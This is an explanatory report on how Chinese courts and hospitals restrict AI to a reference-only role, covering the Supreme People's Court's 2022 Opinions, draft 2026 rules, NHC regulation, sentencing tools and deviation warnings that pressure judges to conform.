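# AI as a reference-only tool in Chinese courts and healthcare

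## How Chinese judges and doctors work, and where AI comes in

Chinese courts and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) widely, under similar reference-only rules. AI output may inform a judge's or doctor's decision but may not be the decision. A court may use AI to help prepare a case, but a judge must decide it. A hospital may use AI to help assess a patient, but a doctor must make the diagnosis and write the prescription. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, sets the rule for judges and issues policy documents that lower courts follow. The National Health Commission (NHC), the central government body that regulates hospitals and doctors, sets the rule for medicine.

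The reference-only rule makes sense only if someone can identify the decision-maker. This is usually easy for a prescription, because one doctor signs it, but who decides a Chinese judgment needs some explanation.

### Who decides a case

China has four levels of court: basic courts in counties and city districts, intermediate courts above them, a high court in each province, and the SPC in Beijing. A single judge hears the simpler cases. An odd-numbered panel of three or more hears the rest and decides by vote. At first instance the panel can include lay assessors, ordinary citizens who sit beside the judges. Each court also has an adjudication committee, made up of the court's president, its vice-presidents and some senior judges, which takes up the most difficult or important cases. The committee has usually not sat through the trial and works from the panel's report. The panel must carry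 out the committee's decision.

Since 2013, reformers have pursued a judicial responsibility system, whose slogan is that those who try a case should decide it, and those who decide it should answer for it. The system moved the courts away from an older practice in which court leaders approved or changed judgments in cases they had not heard.

The SPC acknowledged in its 2024 *Work Report* to the national legislature that the change had gone too far in places. Some courts had handed power to judges and neglected supervision. The quality of trials had slipped, standards had differed between judgments, and documents had contained elementary mistakes. The SPC's remedy was a review in which a court leader, either the president or the head of a division, reads a judge's or panel's proposed ruling. The leader may not change the ruling, but one who disagrees can ask the panel to reconsider, put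 the case to a meeting of specialist judges, or have the president send it to the adjudication committee. The court records each step, and the committee's decision binds both the leader and the panel. Each court sets the range of cases that its leaders review.

Chinese courts had reference-only advice before they had AI. The meeting of specialist judges, for example, gives an advisory opinion that the panel may decline to follow.

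According to the SPC's 2026 *Work Report*, presidents and division heads reviewed 14.163 million cases this way in 2025, equal to about 39% of the 36.2 million cases that the courts concluded that year. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, describes the review as a notable concern of the SPC's president, Zhang Jun. The formal rules leave the decision with the panel, but a judge may find it hard to ignore a superior who asks for a second look, and the rules cannot show how often judges treat such a request as an order.

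Judges in China have less control over the outcome of a case than "the judge decides" may suggest. The single judge or the panel signs the judgment and is responsible for its quality, but colleagues and superiors can press for a different result and the committee can impose one. The SPC insists that software must not take on any of these roles. In the 2026 report, it described AI as "auxiliary" and said that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility.

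### Who may diagnose and prescribe

A doctor in China needs a licence and must register with the institution where they practise. The law on doctors recognises two grades. Fully licensed doctors may diagnose and prescribe independently, while assistant doctors work under a licensed doctor's guidance. Assistant doctors may handle ordinary practice alone in township and village institutions and in county hospitals in remote or hardship areas. The hospital employs its doctors, holds its own licence, and is generally the first to face a claim when treatment goes wrong.

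An internet hospital is a licensed provider whose doctors see patients and prescribe online. A physical hospital must obtain the special licence, alone or with a technology company as partner, so an internet hospital cannot exist only as an app. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide by lawyers at Zhong Lun, counts more than 3,300 internet hospitals at the end of 2024, most of them run by or affiliated with large public hospitals.

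Doctors at China's internet hospitals may offer only follow-up consultations for certain common and chronic diseases, so a patient normally needs an earlier diagnosis in person. That limit may loosen, since Beijing began a pilot of online first visits in 2026. A pharmacist must review each online prescription, and doctors generally may not prescribe controlled drugs online. The hospital must keep consultation records for at least 15 years.

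The other end of the system consists of community health centres in the cities and clinics in the villages. Instead of the full licence, many village doctors hold a rural certificate that allows them to treat common complaints and use medicines from a provincial list. The requirement that a doctor must decide therefore applies both to a specialist with a department full of colleagues and to a village doctor working more or less alone. The village doctor has more to gain from a second opinion from software, but is also less able to notice when that opinion is wrong.

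### The pressures that brought AI in

Courts turned to AI mainly because they have too many cases. The number of cases more than tripled in the decade to 2023, growing by an average of 13% a year. According to the SPC's 2024 report, the average load was 357 cases per judge in 2023, up from 187 in 2017.

Newer figures are not directly comparable with these because the SPC has changed how it counts cases. In 2025 courts began to register disputes before sending them to mediation, and the SPC's total excludes those that mediators then settle. On this basis, the courts took in 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, up 10.8% like for like, and concluded 36.2 million, up 8.9%. The 2023 figures imply about 127,000 judges. If that number has held, each judge concluded about 285 cases in 2025, or more than one every working day. Because the counting changed, the difference between 285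 and the earlier 357 is not evidence that judges' workloads have eased, and the SPC still lists "many cases, few judges" among its unsolved problems.

Civil and commercial disputes made up 62% of the cases that Chinese courts concluded in 2025. Enforcement of earlier judgments and other orders made up another 29%, and criminal cases 4%. Loan disputes were the largest group of first-instance civil cases, with 4.79 million concluded, 14% more than the year before. Loan files tend to contain the same things, namely a contract, a record of payments and a sum outstanding, so there is plenty of work for software that extracts facts from a file and fills in a standard document.

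Courts are also under pressure to rule consistently. Local courts used to build separate computer systems that did not share data, which made it harder to see whether courts in different provinces treated similar disputes alike. The SPC is now moving all courts onto one national platform for handling cases, and its newer AI tools run inside that platform.

China's medical specialists are concentrated in the large hospitals of big cities, and patients in remote areas have had to travel or wait to see them. The exceptions for assistant and village doctors are one response. Another, which Chambers describes, is a programme that links county and township institutions to urban hospitals so that local doctors can consult distant specialists. AI could offer similar support without taking up a specialist's time. However, adoption by patients is high in the richer cities, which are not where doctors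 are scarcest.

### What the software does

Chinese courts have experimented with such tools for two decades. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), an Oxford overview of AI in criminal justice, dates the first to 2006, when a district court in Shandong province introduced software that helped with sentencing. Courts have since added programs that check whether a criminal file contains the required evidence, find past judgments resembling the current case (similar-case search), and alert a judge whose draft departs from the usual outcome (a deviation warning). Other programs write drafts. One in Hainan reportedly cut the time needed to produce a judgment by more than half, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the judgments.

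The latest tools use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and draft documents. A judge might ask one to summarise a 300-page loan file. In *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效*, a title that begins "the judge leads, technology assists", the SPC (2026) described its own model, trained on laws, judicial documents and many past cases. Some intermediate and basic courts are testing it. The news outlet 百姓关注 reported in *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) that 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying out functions first built in Shenzhen.

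Hospitals use AI most visibly on medical images. Software marks possible lung nodules, fractures or diabetic eye disease, and a doctor reads the same image. Other programs warn of dangerous drug combinations or check whether treatment follows the standard steps for a disease. Chambers cites studies and official pilots in which doctors who used such tools worked faster and missed fewer diagnoses, but notes that the evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. A 2024 government guide listed 84 uses for AI in healthcare, and the national insurance authority has added AI-assisted reading of scans to its price list but tightly caps what it will pay.

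Much of the worry about using AI in courts and healthcare comes from two kinds of error, hallucination and automation bias. A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that an AI system presents as fact, as when a model asked for precedents gives the judge a case number that no court ever issued. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may miss a shadow on the lung that they would otherwise have spotted, because the software marked the scan as clear. A hallucinated case does little harm if the judge looks it up, but automation bias may lead the judge to skip that check. Training could help, but the Blavatnik School found that in criminal justice it was generally optional and varied from place to place.

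### Which documents bind

The rules on AI appear in documents with very different levels of authority, and the documents' names can mislead. An SPC "opinion", for instance, is a policy document, not a judge's reasoning in a case. It directs lower courts but ranks below a law. The table lists the documents roughly from strongest to weakest, though it combines two lines of authority, since the SPC does not regulate hospitals and the NHC does not regulate judges.

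| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature or its standing committee | Everyone it covers | Can create any penalty, including prison |
| Judicial interpretation | The SPC, on how courts apply a law | All courts, which may cite it as a basis for judgment | None of its own; it shapes how courts apply those in the law |
| SPC opinions | The SPC | Lower courts, as direction from above | None of their own; a court may discipline its staff |
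| NHC rules | The NHC, sometimes with other agencies | Hospitals, internet hospitals and doctors | Formal ministry rules can set warnings and limited fines; lesser documents rely on penalties in laws and regulations |
| Provincial notice | A provincial department | Institutions in that province | None of its own; officials can inspect and use existing penalties |
| Ethics guideline | A ministry or expert body | Nobody directly; hospitals and developers use it as guidance | None |

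Only the first two rows of the table list law that a judge can base a civil or criminal judgment on. Zhu points out that lower courts may not issue judicial interpretations. The SPC issued just 15 in 2025, and it guides the courts far more often by softer means, such as the 641 "typical cases" it published that year as examples to follow. Communist Party documents are not in the table but carry great weight. In Zhu's reading, a 2025 Party document on the work of the courts has more authority than the SPC's own five-year reform plan.

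Documents with low legal rank can still have a strong effect. Recommended technical standards for health data are nominally voluntary, but regulators refer to them when they license and inspect, so hospitals have little choice but to comply. The NHC's 2022 rules on online treatment bar AI from replacing a doctor in diagnosing or prescribing. The NHC issued them on a trial basis as a notice, which under Chinese law cannot create a new penalty, but they have force because health officials control licences. Chambers lists corrective orders, fines and the loss of a licence as possible consequences of a breach, and reports that provincial health commissions have suspended or revoked licences over repeated violations of the rules on online care.

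Courts have no comparable outside regulator that can revoke a licence. The Blavatnik School found no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings as of August 2025, and identified a set of SPC opinions from 2022 as the main guidance. A judge who relies too heavily on AI would therefore answer first to the court's own hierarchy, through review, appeal or discipline. In November 2026 the SPC was consulting legislators, scholars, lawyers and government departments on new opinions about AI in trials. These would rank no higher than the 2022 opinions.

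## The Supreme People's Court's rule that AI may not decide cases

The reference-only rule for courts comes from one of the 20 articles in the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The court issued the Opinions in December 2022 and released its own English translation at the same time. According to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Policy on AI Judicial Application* (2023), the translation showed that the court expected foreign readers to be interested in its position.

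ChatGPT had appeared only the month before, so the SPC wrote the rule before courts had much experience with large language models (LLMs). But Article 16 already lists LLMs for legal work among the technologies the SPC wanted researchers to develop.

### The four rules in Article 5

The strictest of the four rules in Article 5 is that AI may not decide a case in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. A court therefore may not issue a judgment that a program produced and no judge adopted. The SPC made no exception for small claims or for parties willing to accept a machine's ruling. The power to rule stays with the judge, the panel or the adjudication committee. AI may still help with everything that comes before the ruling.

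The ban in Article 5 is unusual because it applies whatever the level of technology. Many safety rules loosen once a product passes a test, but the SPC did not tie this ban to AI's mistakes, so no test result or reduction in mistakes would qualify an AI system to decide cases. The SPC could still lift the ban, since it can replace its own opinions without new legislation.

Article 5 also allows AI output to be used only as a reference for trying cases or supervising trials. This limit applies to court leaders as well as judges. If software flags a draft judgment as unusual, a division head may ask the judge about it but may not treat the alert as proof that the draft is wrong. The judge may reject the output or adopt some of it, and the article does not prohibit adopting all of it.

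Under the article, responsibility for a judgment ultimately falls on whoever decided it. The SPC used the same Chinese term for the decision-maker as in the slogan of the judicial responsibility system. A judge who signs a flawed AI draft is therefore responsible for it and cannot blame the software. The word "ultimately" may allow a court to pursue the software's supplier as well, but the article does not address this.

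Finally, every kind of user may choose whether to use judicial AI and may stop at any time. A judge who distrusts similar-case search can do without it. Members of the public have the same choice about the services the Opinions cover for them, such as programs that answer questions about lawsuits. On a natural reading, the article gives litigants no right to insist on a judge who works without AI, because they are not the users of the judge's software. Nor does it let a judge opt out of alerts that go to a court leader, because the leader is the user of those alerts.

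A judge's right to refuse AI may also be weaker in practice than on paper. The SPC told courts in Article 18 to guide their staff towards full participation in AI projects, and the Opinions contain no protection for a judge who declines. A busy judge who turns down a drafting tool must also find time to draft without it.

### How widely courts may use AI

Article 5 is the only article that reserves a task for people. Most of the others set out plans for bringing AI into the courts. The SPC wanted a fairly complete set of AI applications by 2025 that would noticeably reduce judges' clerical work. It wanted high-level AI support at every stage of a case by 2030. Articles 8 to 12 list the intended uses.

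| Article | Kind of work | Uses that the SPC told courts to support |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Handling cases | Checking evidence; finding laws and similar cases; assisting with rulings in every category of case; drafting and checking legal documents |
| 9 | Clerical work | Sorting files; separating simple cases from complex ones; producing transcripts; helping to trace and freeze debtors' property |
| 10 | Managing the courts | Deviation warnings; rechecking enforcement cases that courts closed without full payment; detecting irregular conduct and corruption risks |
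| 11 | Services outside the trial | Answering questions about lawsuits and mediation; estimating how a lawsuit might turn out; warning of social risks |
| 12 | New uses | Further applications in any of these fields |

The SPC's list of permitted uses of AI includes drafting, which is about as close to deciding a case as assistance can get. The list covers every category of case, including serious crimes. Article 10 also makes AI part of the supervision of judges, so a judge may receive a draft from one program while another checks the result for signs of error or corruption.

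Some work the SPC classed as clerical has significant consequences for litigants. A program that separates simple cases from complex ones can affect whether one judge or a panel hears a dispute, and tracing and freezing property seriously affects debtors. Article 5 forbids AI from ruling on cases, but it is less clear how far the ban covers procedural and enforcement decisions.

The SPC's Opinions forbid courts from using AI products that break the law, and require systems to be free of discrimination (Article 4) and consistent with public order and official values (Article 7). These conditions apply to a system as a whole and do not bar AI from any stage of a case.

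The SPC thus limited AI's authority much more than its use. A court could use AI at every stage from filing to the draft judgment and still comply with Article 5, as long as a judge made the ruling. Courts have used AI on a large scale, with Shenzhen's courts alone using it in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026).

### Testing and ethics review

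If judges are to rely on AI this much, someone has to find out whether it works. The SPC addressed this in two articles.

Under Article 6, the bodies responsible for an AI system must be able to examine and evaluate it, including how it collects data, interprets legal language and reasons towards a suggested ruling. The system must be explainable, testable and verifiable. When a court starts using a product, users must get a plain description of its functions, performance and limits.

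The explainability requirement is demanding, and the SPC seems to have known that the technology did not yet meet it. Article 16 of the same document lists explainable models for legal search and reasoning among the "key core technologies" that still needed concentrated research. The SPC also set no minimum accuracy or standard test, and did not require courts to publish results. A court could therefore claim to have evaluated a drafting program whether it tested the program on a thousand old cases or only watched a supplier's demonstration.

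Under Article 20, courts are to use ethics reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments to control the risks of AI, through bodies such as a judicial AI ethics committee. The English version refers here only to cybersecurity risks, but the SPC's Chinese text covers safety risks in the use of AI generally. Neither version specifies who sits on a committee or whether it must approve a system before judges start using it. A court could therefore set up a committee that can delay a launch or one that reviews systems already in use, and the first kind would have much more influence.

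### What the Opinions leave out

Suppose an LLM summarises a loan file and omits a repayment of 20,000 yuan. The judge reads the summary but not the bank records, and signs a judgment for the full debt. The borrower loses 20,000 yuan because nobody checked the summary. Yet the judge may still have complied with Article 5, because a judge made the ruling, the summary was arguably only a reference, and responsibility lies with the judge, as the article requires.

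The rule's effect depends on what "reference" means, which the Opinions do not define. The term could cover a judge who consults AI output as one would a dictionary, or one who signs a complete AI draft after a quick read. The Chinese word, *cankao*, does not resolve this, because the SPC also uses it for the "reference cases" in its national case database, which it wants judges to treat as models. A judge used to following those cases could reasonably take an AI reference seriously too. A workable definition would probably have to describe what the judge must do, such as open the source documents behind each key fact, since it is hard to regulate how much weight a judge gives a suggestion.

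The Opinions also do not clearly require a record of what the AI suggested. Article 6 comes closest, because the SPC wanted the process and results of using AI to be traceable, but it did not specify what a court must store, for how long, or who may see it. The rules are stricter for human advice, since courts must record a leader's request to reconsider a ruling.

The reference-only rule is hard to enforce without a record of what the AI suggested. An appeal judge who has only the signed judgment cannot tell whether the first judge weighed the AI's suggestion or copied it. A stored copy of the AI draft would show how much the judge had changed. An unchanged draft would not prove much in a single case, since the judge may have checked it carefully and found it good, but a judge who never changed anything across hundreds of cases would stand out.

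The Opinions give litigants no right to know that AI was used in their case. Article 6 requires a plain description for a product's users. The borrower in the example can appeal and point to the missing repayment, which may well be enough. But a borrower who does not know that an LLM summarised the file has no reason to ask what else it left out. Some errors are harder to spot than a missing repayment. If similar-case search returned an unrepresentative set of past judgments, the losing party might never see the cases that led the judge towards a low award.

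The Opinions contain no penalty for breaking Article 5. In Article 7 the SPC called for ways to investigate responsibility when AI creates ethical risks, but it set no sanction. Any punishment would have to come from the ordinary rules on judges' liability and discipline.

Another gap is that the SPC's power is limited, and its Opinions govern courts but not police or prosecutors. The Blavatnik School of Government lists both groups among the users of AI in Chinese criminal justice, with tasks that include reviewing evidence and supporting decisions on charges. A judge who uses no AI may therefore still receive a case file that AI has influenced.

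Software suppliers can also influence a case. Zheng Xi, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, examines technology companies' role in judicial AI in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (2025). Zheng argues that, as well as building and maintaining court software, these companies in substance process the courts' data, control parts of the procedure and take part in judging. The article recommends limiting their participation, setting technical standards and supervising their work.

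Engineers can "take part in judging" even though they don't sign judgments, because someone has to choose which past cases a search program counts as similar and which facts a summary should include. If an engineer makes those choices without the judge's knowledge, the judge has less practical control but keeps full formal authority, which is all that Article 5 deals with.

### The restatement of March 2026

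On 9 March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the rule in one sentence of the court's annual work report to the national legislature. He said the court would develop AI systems for trials "steadily and prudently", that they would remain auxiliary, and that only judges would bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) presented this as a red line against unchecked AI in the courtroom, though the rule was by then more than three years old.

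The SPC's tone had changed more than its rule. In 2022 it wanted to speed up the "deep integration" of AI with the work of the courts, and in 2026 it stressed caution. Its wording on responsibility was also firmer. Article 5 places responsibility "ultimately" on the decision-maker, whereas Zhang told the legislature that it could rest only with a judge. One sentence in a speech is weak evidence that the SPC meant to change who is liable, but it suggests that the court did not want to share judicial responsibility with software or its makers. The SPC took a similar view of drivers in the same report, which said that a drunk person who switches on driver assistance is still criminally liable.

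Zhang did not fill any of the gaps in the 2022 text, and at least one lawyer wanted more detail. Li Bin, a senior partner at Beijing Hairun Law Firm, thought that judges should go through the details of a case themselves instead of relying on AI summaries, and called for specific guidelines. (This comes from an AI-generated digest that Caixin ran beside its article, with the label "for reference only".)

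The sentence on AI came directly after a passage on the national case-handling platform, which the SPC said would extend supervision to every stage of every case. An annex to the report describes how the platform collects trial data in real time, so that court managers can step in during a case instead of reviewing it afterwards. The SPC reported that regions with more than six months on the platform had better appeal and retrial-petition rates than the national average. This is weak evidence for the platform, because the SPC gave no figures for those regions from before they joined the platform, and they may have differed already. The comparison also provides no evidence about AI. However, the platform could also record what an AI tool suggested and what the judge did next, if the SPC required it.

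### The draft opinions on AI-assisted adjudication

By November 2026 the SPC was drafting the *Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Adjudication*, a document devoted to judges' use of AI. The SPC had issued a separate set of opinions in September 2026, with 24 articles that guide judges in disputes about AI, such as cases over face-swapped videos and self-driving cars.

On 20 November the SPC reported on two meetings at which Zhang Jun had asked for comments on the draft. The speakers included a member of the national legislature, a member of the national political advisory body, ten academics and two lawyers. Officials came from at least eleven central bodies, among them the national prosecutors' office, the police ministry and the internet regulator. *Legal Daily*, an official newspaper on legal affairs, carried much the same account three days later. As of early December 2026 the SPC had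 published neither the draft nor a final version, so its contents are known only from the court's summary.

According to that summary, everyone at the meetings agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them. They also agreed that courts must put the quality of judgments and the public's sense of fairness first, and must never pursue efficiency alone. This is a change in emphasis from the SPC's 2022 Opinions, which repeatedly describe AI as a way to reduce workloads. Judges may not feel the change, because they still have those workloads.

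The participants wanted AI for trials to run inside the courts' internal network, as part of the national platform, and to be trained on authoritative and reliable data. Some argued that this would protect the system from "information pollution", or false and low-quality material from outside. It should also make case files easier to keep confidential. But an internal network does not stop an LLM from hallucinating, because a model trained only on real judgments can still combine them into a judgment that no court issued. The SPC's case database, which is included in the new tools, offers better protection because a judge can look up a case there before citing it.

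The Blavatnik School lists DeepSeek, a widely used Chinese LLM, among the tools in Chinese criminal justice. The SPC says China holds the rights to the model in the SPC's own system, but it did not report whether local courts could keep a different model if they moved it onto the required internal network. It also did not report any penalty for a judge who pastes part of a file into a public chatbot.

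The tools also draw on an internal service that answers judges' legal questions, which could make the problem of notice worse. By early 2026 the service held more than 890,000 answers, and Zhu notes that most are not public. An AI tool could therefore base a suggestion on an answer that the parties cannot read. If the judge adopted the suggestion without giving the source, the losing side would have trouble arguing against it.

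The participants went further than Article 5 on responsibility, agreeing that judges must answer for their trials and that court presidents and division heads must answer for supervising them. In principle this adds a second human check to an AI-assisted judgment, but how much it adds will depend on what the supervisor reads. A division head might notice the missing repayment in the loan file by going back to the evidence, but probably not by reading the same AI summary as the judge.

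Participants at the meetings also agreed that courts should test AI in thorough pilots, expand it gradually and report major matters to their superiors. Courts should not rush ahead to attract attention or to be first. Local courts have had some reason to compete. According to Zheng, a district court in Zhuhai, Guangdong province, launched a platform in September 2024 with what was reportedly the first large AI model developed and trained by a basic court in China. Such experiments were welcome under the 2022 Opinions. The SPC now seems to want fewer local inventions and more central control.

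Some speakers thought that the new tools would demand more of judges' abilities and complicate the training of younger staff. The SPC did not report their reasons, but a likely one is that junior staff learn to judge partly by reading files and writing drafts. If AI does that work, they may find it harder to recognise a bad draft later, when checking drafts is their job. Others suggested that the SPC consult more front-line judges, who would know best how thoroughly busy judges read case files.

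The officials made the most specific requests. They asked the SPC to put the red lines and the "negative list" of forbidden uses into a separate chapter and to make them clearer. This implies that the draft already contains some prohibitions, scattered among other provisions. A separate chapter could go beyond Article 5 if it named particular tasks that AI may not perform, such as assessing whether a witness is truthful or proposing a sentence in a capital case. If it only repeated that AI may not replace the judge, it would make that rule more prominent but add no new limits.

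The officials also wanted the draft to distinguish generative AI, which writes new text, from systems that analyse large sets of data. Generative AI may invent a precedent, while a system that looks for patterns in old judgments may reproduce their flaws. A duty to verify every citation would help catch invented precedents but do little about reproduced flaws.

Their last major request was for testing throughout a system's life: an ethics test before launch, monitoring while judges use it, and an objective assessment at the end. This would give the ethics review in Article 20 the timetable it lacks. The SPC did not report who would carry out the tests, or whether a system that failed would have to be switched off.

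## Court software that compares a judge's draft with past cases

The SPC's 2022 Opinions, which let judges refuse AI, also told courts to support both similar-case lists and deviation warnings. A judge can ignore a list of similar cases without telling anyone, but a deviation warning makes the disagreement visible, and someone then has to deal with it. Whether the software remains advisory depends mostly on what a judge must do after disagreeing with it.

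### From the case file to the warning

The software starts by extracting facts from the electronic file, and any fact it misses will distort the later steps. *上海"数字法院"（二期）*, a tender from 2025 or later for new software in Shanghai's courts, lists what the software should look for in a drunk-driving case, including the driver's blood alcohol level, who was to blame for any accident, and whether the driver fled. Under the tender, the software should also link its conclusions to the evidence so that a judge can check them.

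The software then searches for similar cases. It scores past judgments for their resemblance to the current case, and under the Shanghai specification it shows the judge only those that score at least 70. The results also depend on which judgments it searches. The SPC's 2020 guidance limited similar-case searches to judgments from the SPC and from courts in the same province. In *司法正义的区差规律*, a study of regional differences in sentencing, Jiang and Sun (2024) interpret this limit as the SPC's acknowledgement that such differences exist. Past cases also differ in authority. Judges must refer to the SPC's "guiding cases", which a former judge quoted by the Supreme People's Court Monitor calls de facto binding, but an ordinary judgment from a neighbouring court does not have that force.

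The software then compares the draft with the usual outcome. A platform at the high court of Jiangsu province predicts a sentence and calculates how far the judge's sentence is from it, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI-assisted judging, tried a similar method, training a model on 460,486 published judgments and using its predictions to identify unusual sentences. Legal experts examined two of the flagged cases, too few to show how many were flagged wrongly.

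The Jiangsu platform issues a warning if the gap between a judge's draft and past cases exceeds a fixed threshold. Courts differ in who receives such warnings. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on court technology, describes a reminder for the judge to double-check. *被敞视的法官* (Fan, 2024), an article on the digital surveillance of judges, describes warnings that help court presidents and division heads supervise. The Jamestown Foundation describes a system that alerts a higher court, where a person decides whether to step in. A judge can freely ignore a reminder that no one else sees, but ignoring it becomes riskier when a superior can see it too.

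### The 206 System and Xiao Baogong

Shanghai's 206 System assists with criminal cases from detention to sentencing. The city's high court developed it with iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, and more than 400 officials from the courts, prosecutors' offices and police advised about 300 of the company's staff. They first built automatic checks that the file contained each required item of evidence. *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) describes a robbery and murder trial in January 2019 at which a Shanghai court used the system to display evidence as people referred to it and to transcribe what they said.

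For sentencing, the 206 System takes in more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. It returns similar cases and a recommended sentence. According to *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026), judges and prosecutors can see these results, but defence lawyers cannot, and often do not know that anyone has used the system.

Prosecutors may show the prediction to a defendant while negotiating a guilty plea. In 87% of criminal cases in China, defendants plead guilty in return for leniency, and under the law courts should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommended sentence in these cases. The software's prediction can therefore reach the judge as the prosecutor's recommendation. The SPC's reference-only rule does little to prevent this, because it does not bind prosecutors.

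Using data from Shanghai's prosecutors, Wu and Lin found that cases took 23% less time with AI assistance. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. The difference is evidence that the system predicts well what judges will accept, as expected of software trained on their past verdicts. It is weaker evidence that the sentences were right. Prosecutors may also have used AI more often in straightforward cases.

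Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, classify Shanghai's system as decision support because it provides a reference and the judge makes the decision. They contrast it with a system in Suzhou that writes the judgment in simple cases for the judge to confirm.

Xiao Baogong is a commercial sentencing tool named after Judge Bao, a Song dynasty official famous for his honesty. The Blavatnik School lists "Xiao Baogong" and "Little Judge Bao" as separate tools, but they are probably the same product, since the second name translates the first. In the original version, the user selects the place, the offence and circumstances such as a confession or compensation for the victim. The tool then recommends a sentencing range and shows the effect of each circumstance in a table. Prosecutors and judges use it but can ignore its suggestions.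 The company has also offered it to the public online, so a defence lawyer could run the same calculation.

The developers of Xiao Baogong launched an LLM under the same name in August 2025. They trained it on more than 200 million judgments and 4.2 million laws and regulations, according to Gizmochina (2025). A judge can spot a wrong entry in a table of circumstances fairly easily, but may find it harder to work out why an LLM suggested a sentence of 30 months instead of 20.

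### Must a judge explain a refusal?

In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese judges had to consult AI on every case and give written reasons if they rejected its recommendation. Such a national rule would be hard to reconcile with the right to refuse AI, which the Supreme People's Court (SPC) set out five months later.

The SPC's 2020 guidance imposes a narrower duty to search for similar cases. Judges must do so when a case is going to a meeting of specialist judges or the adjudication committee, when the law on a question is unclear or unsettled, when a court leader asks for a search, or when a case otherwise needs one. The judge must report on the search, either in the panel's discussions and the trial report or in a separate report, and the court keeps this record with the case file. In a separate report, the judge must explain whether they followed the cases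 found. This resembles the newspaper's claim, but the judge is explaining the use of past judgments, not the rejection of an AI's verdict, and could find those judgments with an ordinary database.

Some of the SPC's reasons to want better searches had little to do with AI. Sixth Tone reported that some lower courts had cited a "phantom opinion", possibly because overworked or inexperienced judges had relied on search engines such as Baidu.

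Software for the task was widespread. Fan cites figures showing that by the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had systems that suggested similar cases automatically, and 3,191 had systems that could help write the search report. The figures do not show how many judges had to use the software.

Scholars' accounts of deviation warnings are closer to the newspaper's report. Soon after the SPC issued its 2022 Opinions, Svetlicinii wrote in *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system* that an inconsistency warning would require the judge to give additional explanations. Drawing on fieldwork and court documents, Luo (2026) writes in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that similar-case searches are mandatory and that judges whose drafts depart from past rulings must justify this to court leaders before proceeding.

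The 2022 report therefore seems wrong as a description of national law but fairly close to the practice Luo describes. The right to refuse AI probably does not prevent that practice, since it does not seem to cover alerts sent to court leaders.

### A draft of 20 months

In a hypothetical theft case, the software finds 40 similar cases, most with sentences of 30 to 36 months, and predicts 33 months. The judge drafts a sentence of 20 months because the defendant repaid the victim on the morning of the trial and the victim forgave the theft. The software missed the repayment, which appears only in the trial transcript.

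The draft is 13 months below the prediction, a gap of 39%. If the court has set the threshold at 25%, the judge and the division head receive a warning, and the judge must explain the sentence before issuing it. The judge can easily do so here by pointing to the transcript. It would be harder if the judge had been lenient because the defendant seemed truly sorry, and the division head could then ask the judge to reconsider.

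The judge could also avoid all this by raising the sentence to 25 months, just inside the threshold. That takes a few seconds and adds five months to the defendant's prison term. Nobody has ordered the change, and the judgment complies with the reference-only rule because a judge made the decision. If the court publishes the judgment, the 25-month sentence may join the past cases that the software searches. A future draft of 20 months would then look slightly more unusual than if this judge had kept to 20.

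Suppose the judge had also overlooked the repayment and drafted a sentence of 33 months. The sentence would be too long, but the software would give no warning because it would match the prediction exactly. A deviation warning can catch unjustified departures from past cases, but it can't catch a judge who follows those cases when a different sentence is justified.

### Equal treatment and the pressure to conform

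The main argument for these tools is that a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, Wu Yuhao (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that the judge's identity explained between 5% and 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, a few departed from it considerably, and even fewer did so for several offences.

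The SPC also wants to supervise judges effectively, and China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) links this aim to its promotion of consistent rulings. Svetlicinii connects it to the end of the system in which superiors approved judgments. Judges gained more independence, and the SPC needed another way to keep their rulings consistent and prevent corruption. If the judge in the theft case had drafted a 20-month sentence in return for a bribe, the warning would have given the division head a reason to review it. However, a corrupt judge who knew the threshold could avoid the warning by choosing 25 months.

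Luo objects that the warnings create a presumption against independent reasoning. A provincial high court described the change to him as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Fan explains that judges might give in even when nobody threatens them, because courts use performance scores to decide bonuses and promotions, and judges score best by limiting their own discretion and meeting formal standards. Wu and Lin found a related automation bias among prosecutors, who had difficulty departing from the system's number once they had seen it.

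Papagianneas and Junius (2023) argue in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* that discouraging judges from dissenting may be one of the software's aims, and they criticise other scholars who worry about this effect for treating it as a side effect. They argue that official documents present consistency and control from above as part of judicial fairness. If they are right, a judge who raises the sentence from 20 to 25 months is responding much as the system's designers intended.

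The reference cases can also be unrepresentative. Guo and Yang warn that AI may fail to reduce sentencing disparities or even widen them, and that the data may be incomplete or inaccurate. In 2020, for example, Beijing's courts published about 83% of their criminal judgments and Tibet's only about 40%. Sentences from a past crackdown on crime may stay in the data after it ends, which makes an ordinary sentence look lenient.

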